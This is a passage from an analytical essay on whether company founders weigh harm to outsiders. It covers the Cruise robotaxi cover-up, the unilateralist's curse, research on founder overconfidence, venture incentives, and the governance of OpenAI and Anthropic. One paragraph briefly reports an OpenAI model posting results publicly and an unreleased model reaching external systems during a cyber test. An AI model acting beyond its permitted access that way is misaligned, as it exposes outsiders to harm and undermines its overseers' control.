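The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what followed, and Cruise published the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise's staff planned to show a video of it and let the video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had blamed their car for the first collision. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless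 permit.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that GM was also the firm's client, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety regulator a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise's written report the day after the crash left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash, although it had sent the regulator the video.

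Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise had stopped all its driverless rides and lost its chief executive. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The data do not show that Cruise, the faster company, had more dangerous cars than Waymo. IIHS had mileage figures only for Waymo, so it could not work out a crash rate for Cruise. The Cruise crash revealed a fault that a programmer could fix. Cruise lost its permit largely because of how it handled the information, and iterative deployment depends on companies sharing such information. The backlash that Kalra feared did come, but it was directed at Cruise, while Waymo kept expanding.

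### When a company can learn from release

Releasing a product to learn from its failures works best under four conditions. The harm has to be visible, or the company learns nothing. It should be small, because someone suffers it before the company fixes the product, and reversible, so that the fix helps that person. It should also fall on people who accepted the risk.

An ordinary software bug meets all four conditions. When a new version of a website fails to load, users complain within minutes, and engineers restore the old version. The people affected chose to use the site and have lost a little time. But a bug that leaks private messages does not meet all four, because the leak cannot be reversed.

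Self-driving cars meet some of the conditions for moving fast safely. A crash is hard to miss, although a regulator can still miss the worst part of one, as happened with Cruise. Each crash hurts few people, and a company can stop its whole fleet at once, but it cannot undo a death or serious injury. Passengers have accepted the risk, but other road users have not, including the woman an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The best answer to that objection is that pedestrians benefit too. Waymo reports that its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, so even pedestrians who never agreed to the risk are safer around them. This answer depends on the cars being safer, which a company releasing a new model may not know yet.

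An AI model that can carry out cyberattacks fails most of the conditions if a company releases it to everyone. Attackers hide what they do, and a victim who discovers a break-in may never learn that a model helped. Many people can use the same model at once, so the damage may not stay small. The company can close an attacker's account, but it cannot recover stolen data. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot withdraw the model either. Most of the victims are not the company's customers.

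Defenders of release can reply that delay also does harm, because the same model can find weaknesses for people who want to repair them. That is a good reason to give those people access first. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or releasing only the tools they produce. Such limits keep the number of users small, which makes them easier to monitor than they would be after a general release.

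Even an internal trial can affect people outside the company. OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to GitHub. The company soon closed the post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI could not take the method back. In August 2026 it tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

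## The case that founders are poorly placed to weigh harm to others

A warning changes what a company does only if someone with authority acts on it, and in many technology companies that person is the founder. Some critics argue that people who start companies are unusually optimistic and stay that way. Others blame investors for rewarding founders who take large risks, or think that power and a sense of mission make founders hard to talk out of a mistake. Few accuse founders of wanting to hurt anyone. The evidence for these arguments is uneven, and several also apply to other people in the company.

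### Who goes ahead

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate a general problem. If any one of several people can go ahead alone, the person who thinks best of the idea decides whether it happens. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is good for all and honestly estimates a project's value, but each estimate may be too high or too low.

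Suppose a project's true value is −1, meaning it does more harm than good, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person will go ahead only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If N people judge independently and each has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. That is 58% for five people and 82% for ten. Those who go ahead believe, on average, that the project is worth about +0.5.

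Founders are the people who chose to go ahead with an idea. Others just as able may have considered the same idea and judged it too dangerous, but they don't work at the company and have no part in its discussions of safety. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online companion to a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies this to OpenAI. It argues that some people already worried in 2015 that a superintelligent machine would be very hard to control, and that none of them founded the company. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by the founder of an AI safety organisation, makes the related point that the sceptical, risk-averse thinking that best detects a catastrophe seldom wins over investors or launches products. The essay offers no data for this opinion, but its author wants more founders and has no obvious reason to disparage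 them.

In the model, requiring a majority vote would remove most of the problem. The five people would start the harmful project about 3% of the time and a good one, with a true value of +1, about 97% of the time. Giving each of them a veto would work much less well, because at least one person would mistakenly block the good project 58% of the time. A company that lets any safety reviewer stop any launch should expect to lose some useful products.

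These figures rest on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. Would-be founders who have read the same papers and talked to the same investors will tend to share their errors, so having five of them matters less. Unlike Austin, a founder also can't act alone, because somebody has to put up the money. But only one investor among many has to say yes, and that will often be the most hopeful one.

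Bostrom and colleagues advise people to defer more to the group, but admit that this might not have improved history. People who ignored their contemporaries often brought about what almost everyone now regards as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness helped.

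Most bad ideas for companies lose money for investors who accepted the risk, and having many founders try different things is a good way to find the few ideas that work. The curse is a stronger argument against founders when the losses fall on outsiders, as Austin's did.

### Overconfidence

A hopeful founder might become more realistic after years of running a company. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) tested this in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* by comparing founders who were still chief executives with hired chief executives in four ways. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed firms, from 2008 to 2012.

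Founders used substantially fewer negative words than other chief executives, both in their personal tweets and when discussing results with investors on conference calls. Better company performance did not seem to explain the difference. Founders' companies were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high. Lee and colleagues also looked at stock options that the executives could already have exercised at a profit. A chief executive's wealth usually depends heavily on the company, so it is often prudent to exercise such options and invest the money elsewhere. Founders' handling of their options suggested that they were more likely to think the market undervalued their companies.

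Cheerful tweets are weak evidence of overconfidence, because part of a chief executive's job is to sell the company. Forecasts are better evidence, because they can later be checked against actual earnings. Executives who hold on to their options are risking their own money, but it is less clear what this measures. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the standard options-based measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Those who held on to their options had many of the traits that people associate with overconfidence, but they also scored lower on general ability. Some of what looks like overconfidence may therefore be poor management.

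Hendricks, Lang and Merkley (2022), in *Through the eyes of the founder*, found that founder-led companies also write annual reports that are more optimistic than their current or later earnings justify. According to a summary of the same title from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where two of them worked, they analysed 11,285 reports from 2,061 companies, about 30% of which were led by founders at the time. The excess optimism was smaller at companies that used one of the four biggest audit firms, had more analysts following them or faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Outside scrutiny may therefore restrain a founder's optimism, or at least its expression. But auditors and analysts study a company's finances, where most harm to others does not appear.

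In younger companies, by contrast, founders overestimated revenue by about 15% and other chief executives by about 27%, according to Bdaily's *Founder CEOs less likely to exaggerate their forecasts to investors* (2021). The figures come from *The sandwich game* (Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues, 2021), which studied the forecasts that chief executives gave to investors who had already backed them. The founders may have been better at handling investors rather than more realistic. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* notes that the most optimistic executives got a reputation as risky and that their optimism did not help them raise more money. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that founders are always less realistic.

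Replacing a founder may not help, because boards also tend to choose overconfident people. The World Economic Forum's *How biases influence CEOs throughout their careers* (2021) describes research in which overconfident candidates were more likely to become chief executives. This may be because boards judge candidates by past results, and some of the best results belong to people who took large risks and were lucky.

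These studies also do not directly test the claim about harm. They measure optimism about earnings and share prices, and a chief executive who expects too much profit may still be careful about brakes or privacy. Owners have good reason to like an optimist, since Deshmukh, Goel and Howe (2021), in *When Do Optimistic CEOs Enhance Firm Value?*, estimate that a chief executive's optimism adds 17–23% to a company's value. The estimate does not cover effects on anyone other than shareholders.

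In the example of the invented $100m company, whose product had a 5% chance of a $2bn accident, optimism about the risk would change the decision only if the founder cared about harm to outsiders. A founder who looked only at the company's accounts would release the product whether the risk was 5% or 1%. A founder who counted the harm to outsiders would wait if they knew the risk was 5%, but would release the product if optimism led them to believe it was 1%.

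The best reply is that founders know their products better than anyone a board could hire. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) studied companies that changed leader because a founder had died or fallen ill, so the change was less likely to have been caused by the company's troubles. Innovation fell by about 10%. Someone who understands a product well enough to keep improving it may also notice faults that a newcomer would miss. But innovation is only indirect evidence of the ability to notice faults, and a founder who knows about a fault may still not delay a launch to fix it.

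### What investors want from founders

Unlike investors, founders have a strong reason to be careful, because most of their money and years of their work are in one company. About three-quarters of founders backed by venture capital get nothing when their investors sell their stakes or the company fails. A venture fund can afford such failures. In one large investor's records, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns.

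In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capital investors more often have to persuade cautious founders to gamble than hold reckless founders back. This reverses the usual account, in which investors watch over founders to stop them from wasting money or taking reckless chances.

They illustrate this with an invented company that needs $20m from investors. It can follow a cautious or a risky plan, and its final value also depends on whether conditions are good or bad early on and later. The four combinations of conditions are equally likely. The investors hold preferred stock, which entitles them to their $20m back before the founder gets anything, and then to a share of what is left.

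| Conditions, early then late | Company's value, cautious plan | Company's value, risky plan | Left after the first $20m, cautious plan | Left after the first $20m, risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | $12m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bad, good | $25m | $50m | $5m | $30m |
| Good, bad | $20m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Good, good | $75m | $150m | $55m | $130m |
| Average | $33m | $50m | $15m | $40m |

The founder in this example dislikes risk, and the first $1m is worth as much to her as the next $3m. If she and the investors all held ordinary shares, she would choose the cautious plan, because it always leaves her with something. If the investors hold preferred stock instead, she chooses the risky plan, because both plans leave her with nothing in two of the four cases and the risky plan pays her far more in the other two.

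She still carries a lot of risk. The risky plan pays her $30m on average, but she gets nothing half the time, and she would accept a guaranteed payment of about $12.75m instead. Investors can improve the deal by buying $2m of her shares early if the company is doing well. Her average payout stays at $30m, but she keeps some money even if the company later fails, which makes the deal worth about $2.5m more to her. Investors can also promise not to replace her, or to find her a new job or a face-saving buyer if the company collapses. These promises are hard to write into a contract, so investors build a reputation for being friendly to founders.

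Broughman and Wansley call this an implicit bargain, in which founders take the gamble investors want and get cash, security and a soft landing in return. Others affected by the gamble have no part in the bargain. In the example, the risky plan raises the company's average value by $17m. If it also did more than $17m of extra expected harm to outsiders, society would be better off with the cautious plan, but the founder and her investors would still prefer the risky one.

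Founders have gained power, as this account predicts. Investors controlled 37% of boards after a company's first large funding round in 2002, but 10% in 2017. In the mid-1990s, 40% of founders who ran their companies had lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% replaced the founder within four years. Companies with dual-class shares have risen from under 10% of venture-backed stock market listings in the 1990s and 2000s to around 30%.

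There is less direct evidence that investors ask for recklessness in return, because their advice is private. Broughman and Wansley rely partly on investors' public recommendations, including Hoffman's advice on blitzscaling, and partly on founders' accounts. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance start-up Zenefits, recalled that when he told an investor on his board he planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, the investor told him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits later got into trouble for letting staff sell insurance without a licence. Conrad had a motive to spread the blame, but his account shows how an investor's growth target can lead to rule-breaking elsewhere in the company.

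Some of this may have simpler explanations. So much money has gone into venture capital that investors may be giving founders power just to win deals. At FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that stole billions of dollars from its customers, the investors had not taken board seats, which looks more like inattention than a plan. The example also assumes a founder with no other wealth, so it describes a first-time founder much better than Elon Musk, who was already extremely rich when he started xAI.

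Even with these doubts, the argument counts against investors at least as much as founders. If Broughman and Wansley are right, moving votes from a founder to a venture fund would shift control to the side that wants more risk.

### Power and attention to other people

Power might also change how founders think about other people. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone and others to recall someone having power over them, then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. People who had recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's point of view.

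Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments with more than 3,000 participants, tried to replicate this finding and found no clear effect. Recalling a moment of power for a few minutes is also very different from running a company for 20 years, so neither result is much evidence about founders.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came closer to the question in 2015, with experiments that used real money. They assigned some participants to be leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Some choices gave the leader more but reduced the group's total earnings, much as a company can profit from harm to outsiders. Leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to make such choices. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too. These leaders knew what they were costing other people, so the experiments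 are evidence that power makes people more selfish, but they provide little evidence about whether people with power stop noticing harm. The sums were also small, and the leaders had no reputation to lose.

The pattern is less clear in real companies. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a large survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks than hired executives, but that the difference was smaller among those who also chaired the board. If power made founders reckless, one might expect the difference to be larger in that group. Perhaps chairing the board makes hired executives behave more like founders, which would shrink the gap.

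Founder control can cause harm even if power doesn't change how founders think. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, one person approves the harmful project 16% of the time, and a majority of five approves it 3% of the time. A founder who can overrule a board of five therefore makes that mistake about five times as often as the board would, without being any more selfish or optimistic than its other members. The founder also wrongly rejects good projects more often, so this is a reason to seek a second opinion, but not always to delay. The argument also assumes that board members see the evidence and think for themselves, so a board made up of the founder's friends would add very little.

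### "Better us than someone worse"

The founders of the leading AI companies fit poorly with the claim that founders overlook harm. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. They went ahead because they thought somebody else would build the technology anyway.

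Altman made this argument to Musk in a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the project support regulation. In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI wrote that it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

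By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and who would control it. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let him become a dictator if he chose. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They saw that replacing Google with somebody better would achieve little if nobody could check the replacement.

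A group that included Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls the company's position a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Musk started xAI in 2023 and later gave a more fatalistic version of this argument. In a statement quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he said he held back for years and then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

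*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that this reasoning really motivates people in the industry. It notes that AI researchers now say China will get there first if they stop, but did not say so when OpenAI began. However, Altman's email shows that the same argument was made about Google from the start.

The "better us" claim may well be true. Suppose a careless company is certain to build a dangerous system and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a more careful company with a 10% risk enters, and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%, so the careful founders are right to enter. They may also develop safety methods that the other company copies.

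But if their entry makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The argument therefore depends on three judgements: that the technology is coming anyway, that the newcomer will be more careful than its rivals, and that its arrival will not make the others less careful. Founders are badly placed to make the second judgement, because they are comparing their own intentions with the conduct they have seen in others. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since those who most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to enter.

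OpenAI's founders thought they would be better than Google, and Anthropic's thought they could do better than OpenAI. Each group may have been right, but together they added two well-funded companies to the field. Each new company also gave the next group of founders another rival to cite as a reason for starting their own.

If Anyone Builds It compares Amodei's estimate with the standard for bridges, which engineers design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years. No engineer would open a bridge with a 10% chance of killing someone. The comparison fairly shows how unusual the risk is, but it misses Amodei's defence that if Anthropic refused to build AI, others would build a more dangerous version. An engineer who refuses to build a bridge doesn't face that problem. Amodei's estimate also covers the danger from AI as a whole, rather than the part Anthropic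 adds.

A company that justifies its risks by pointing to a less careful rival has no clear point at which to stop. It can defend a 15% risk for as long as a rival runs 20%, and the people exposed to either risk have no say. OpenAI did set a limit in its 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. Under the charter, OpenAI itself would judge whether any rival met that description.

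## The case for leaving founders in control

Defenders of founder control argue that a founder whom shareholders can't dismiss is free to turn down investors' money, accept a costly delay and plan for decades, while a hired manager has to satisfy shareholders every quarter. The argument holds only if the founder wants to prevent harm.

### What secure control allows

For the invented $100m company, releasing the product early left the company $23.5m better off on average and society $70m worse off. A hired chief executive who waited would have to explain the lost $23.5m to shareholders who could dismiss her. If a founder with a tenth of the shares and a majority of the votes ran the company instead, the other shareholders could not stop her from waiting. Waiting would cost them about $21m and her about $2.35m, which she might give up to protect strangers even if she would never give up $23.5m.

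Extra votes make it cheaper for a founder to act on any preference, not only one for safety. If she rushes a product out because she wants to be famous for being first, the other shareholders again bear nine-tenths of any loss to the company.

Founders may also think further ahead. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, cites earlier research in which founders pursued long-term goals while other chief executives paid more attention to quarterly earnings. Suppose a redesign costs $10m this year and saves the company $4m a year in repairs and claims from the fourth year on. A manager who expects to leave after four years would see only $4m of those savings, while a founder who expects to stay for 20 years would see $68m. But if the redesign protected only strangers who would never sue, it would save the company nothing, however long the founder stayed.

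Investors have increasingly accepted founders' terms. In 2014, 3 of the 53 technology companies that listed on American stock exchanges had dual-class shares, according to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026). In 2025, 15 of 31 did. Across all industries, 41% of companies that listed in 2025 had dual-class shares, compared with about 10% of those that have listed since 1980.

Technology investors haven't obviously done worse when founders keep control. Ritter compared newly listed companies with older ones of similar size and valuation. Over three years, technology companies with dual-class shares beat their matches by an average of 18.6 percentage points, while single-class ones trailed theirs by 2.4 points. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies did about equally badly. Founder control may not have caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising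 companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. The returns also don't measure harm to people outside the company.

### Stock options and product recalls

Some of the most direct evidence on safety comes from product recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using recall data from 2004 to 2011. It compared the share of each executive's pay that came as stock options over two years with recalls in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The researchers argued that executives with many options have more to gain than to lose from haste, which leads to mistakes in design and production.

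The link between stock option pay and product safety problems was weaker for founders. In his own account of the study, *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (2015), Adam Wowak describes founders as "more or less immune" to the effect, perhaps because they care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. A more mundane possibility is that a founder who already owns shares worth $500m has little reason to behave differently because of another $5m in options.

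Either way, the result shows only that founders' recalls depend less on their option pay. It doesn't show that founders have fewer recalls, because founder-led companies could have more recalls than others at every level of option pay and still produce the same finding. The practical lesson for boards is about hired managers, for whom options may be a mistake in a company that makes drugs or food.

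### Long-serving chief executives

Companies with long-serving chief executives have fewer recalls, as one might expect if job security made people more careful. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) studied 125 listed companies that appointed 307 new chief executives and announced 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Among similar companies, the rate of recalls was 77% higher during roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later.

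The researchers think recalls rose early because a new chief executive could blame the previous one for a faulty product, and fell after a few years because there was nobody else to blame, not because the products became safer. Two further results support this explanation. The early rise was larger when the company had forced out the previous chief executive, and the later fall was larger for recalls that the company had more freedom to avoid.

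A founder who has always run the company has no predecessor to blame. Indiana University's summary of the research, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), gives the example of Peloton, an exercise company that hesitated to recall dangerous treadmills when its co-founder John Foley was chief executive. The lead researcher thought Foley knew he would take the blame. One case proves little, but founders who stay for decades keep their companies from bringing in a new chief executive who could admit old faults without being blamed for them.

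A count of recalls is an awkward measure of safety because a voluntary recall is a manager's decision to disclose bad news, as Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out. The count therefore rises with both the number of faults and the company's candour. Suppose one toymaker sells ten dangerous products and recalls three, while another sells three and recalls all three. Their recall counts are identical, although the first has left seven dangerous products in people's homes. The same ambiguity affects the option-pay study, though it would be odd if options made executives more candid.

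The best argument for job security is that hired managers have reason to fear losing their jobs if they do the right thing and recall a faulty product promptly. According to *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, companies are more likely to replace their chief executives after recalls, especially recalls that were proactive and offered customers extensive remedies. A founder with a majority of the votes can order such a recall without fear of being replaced.

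But founders usually own a lot of shares, and ownership seems to have the opposite effect. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) examined how long companies took to recall faulty devices, using 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device makers from 2002 to 2015. Timing is a better measure than the number of recalls because every case starts with a fault that the company eventually admitted. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer, especially when the fault was severe. The delay did not help shareholders, since share prices fell further after slow recalls than after quick ones.

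The study does not separate founders from other chief executives with large stakes. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people who own more of a company protect its customers better. A chief executive whose fortune depends on the share price may hope that a safety problem will go away.

Very few studies directly compare safety or misconduct at founder-led companies with that at others. In one of the closest, Nishikawa found that American listed companies led by founders were less likely to be sued. This favours founders, but victims can sue only over harm they have noticed and traced to a company. In a separate sample of S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2014, Nishikawa found that founders took more operational risk and less financial risk. Love for the company could explain both, if founders bet on bold products but avoid debt that could sink it. Neither result measures how many people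 the products hurt.

A better test would track injuries or safety violations at companies whose founder died or fell ill, as *Til Death Do Us Part* did for innovation. Until someone does this on a large scale, the company data are not good evidence that founders are generally safer or more dangerous than the people who would replace them.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

The AI companies' founders have written unusual rules about their own power, which make it clearer who could stop a release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, controlled the business that sold its products. Altman had helped design this structure so that commercial pressure could not determine how OpenAI built powerful AI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

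In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost its confidence. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed the board to take him back, as did venture capitalists and staff who held valuable stakes in the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

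OpenAI's board could formally have stopped any release, since it could dismiss anyone who refused to obey. But when it dismissed Altman, it nearly lost the company, which investors had valued at more than $80bn. Altman won without extra votes because the people who could quit supported him, so a rule limiting founders' votes would not have changed the outcome.

The affair is an imperfect test because the board was trying to remove a person, not delay a product. Staff might have accepted a clearly explained three-month delay. They also had money at stake, so their threat is weak evidence about whether the board was right about Altman.

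The law professor Jesse Fried, who studied the episode with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while the board members who cared most about safety left, as did leading safety researchers. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and let independent directors overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there, which the directors had been trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors empowered to protect a mission can damage both the investors and the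 mission. Their evidence covers only three companies, and the third, Anthropic, had not yet had a comparable crisis.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made its business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

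That committee could therefore stop a release without dismissing anybody, which is an improvement on 2023. Fried doubts that much else has changed. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the business. Directors who vetoed an important product would face the same staff and investors as their predecessors. Fried also thinks that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who agreed to the new terms to loosen them.

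### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic gave its founders more formal power than Altman had, and also gave some to outsiders. The company filed to go public in October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The co-founders direct that vote by majority. If they cannot reach one, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a separate single share that lets it elect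 a majority of the board.

The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, and four of them, with about 6%, can decide how the controlling share votes. After the listing, each founder also had about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the controlling share, this gives the seven about 61% of the vote when they agree. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Because the controlling share carries no right to profits, they can give that money away and still decide how the share votes.

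Public shareholders could not stop the founders from delaying a release. At the price of the initial sale, a delay that cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth would cost the seven founders about $15bn on paper, $12bn of it from money they have pledged to give away. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns investors in its filing that it may forgo opportunities for the sake of its mission.

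A delay would also be expensive for Anthropic. The company has agreed to pay about $450bn for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That averages $11–16bn a quarter, against revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026. Existing products would still earn money during a delay, and Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford to wait a while. But investors supplied that money expecting rapid growth, and the cloud bills will be due whether or not the next model is ready.

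It is less clear who could stop a release that the founders wanted. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can elect and remove most of the directors, so it could keep replacing them until a majority was willing to stop the release.

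By thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust. OpenAI's staff sided with their founder in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. Empty seats can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October, which left three trust directors and three others, and that the chief executive could break a tie. Shortly before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed, which made its power hard for outsiders to judge.

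The trustees may not see vetting AI models as their job. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Thezvi thought they looked like a good group for governing a company but not for AI safety.

In June 2026, before Anthropic published the terms of its listing, Fried preferred its arrangement to OpenAI's. A large majority of investors could end the trust at that time, and he thought this would make the trustees choose their fights carefully. Letting founders and staff, rather than investors, overrule the trust protects Anthropic from trustees who blunder as OpenAI's board did, but it also weakens the trust when the founders themselves are the problem.

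### When the founder is wrong

Secure control makes a company's safety depend more on one person or a small group. Suppose that hired managers, constrained by their boards, all run a 5% risk of a disaster. Without that constraint, seven in ten founders run a 1% risk and the other three run a 15% risk. Most founders are then much safer than a hired manager, but their average risk is 5.2%, slightly higher than the managers'. Examples of careful founders therefore don't show that founder control is safer on average, because the reckless founders account for most of the risk and nobody can remove them.

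A sincere founder can also be mistaken about the facts, and the evidence on overconfidence suggests that some will be. Shareholders are not good at protecting outsiders, but they sometimes raise safety concerns. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes outweigh everyone else's, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn over the issue.

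A founder's values may also change. Someone who meant to put safety first at a company of 50 people may feel differently with thousands of employees to pay and a rival close behind. Anthropic guards against this by dividing the founders' power among seven people, so one founder who changes course cannot redirect the company alone. This is better than relying on one person, but all seven came from OpenAI and some have known each other for more than a decade, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

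The group can also shrink and still keep its controlling share until it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each remaining founder has one vote within the group, so if four left, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the vote in one of the world's most valuable companies. Once the controlling share disappears, the trust would still elect most of the board, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms. This arrangement would make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the company and for shareholders to remove a bad board.

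Even founders whom nobody can dismiss may decline to slow down. The votes held by Anthropic's founders protect them from shareholders but not from competition with OpenAI or Google. On Thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not adopt pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in AI capability, unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

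## The case that competition forces companies to cut safety

Critics who blame competition think a careful leader in a race would end up making much the same decisions as a careless one. A race here means a contest in which finishing first brings a large extra reward and being careful slows a company down. For the invented $100m company, waiting cost $30m because a rival might release first, but that example treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race the rival is making the same calculation, and when either company hurries, the other has more reason to hurry too.

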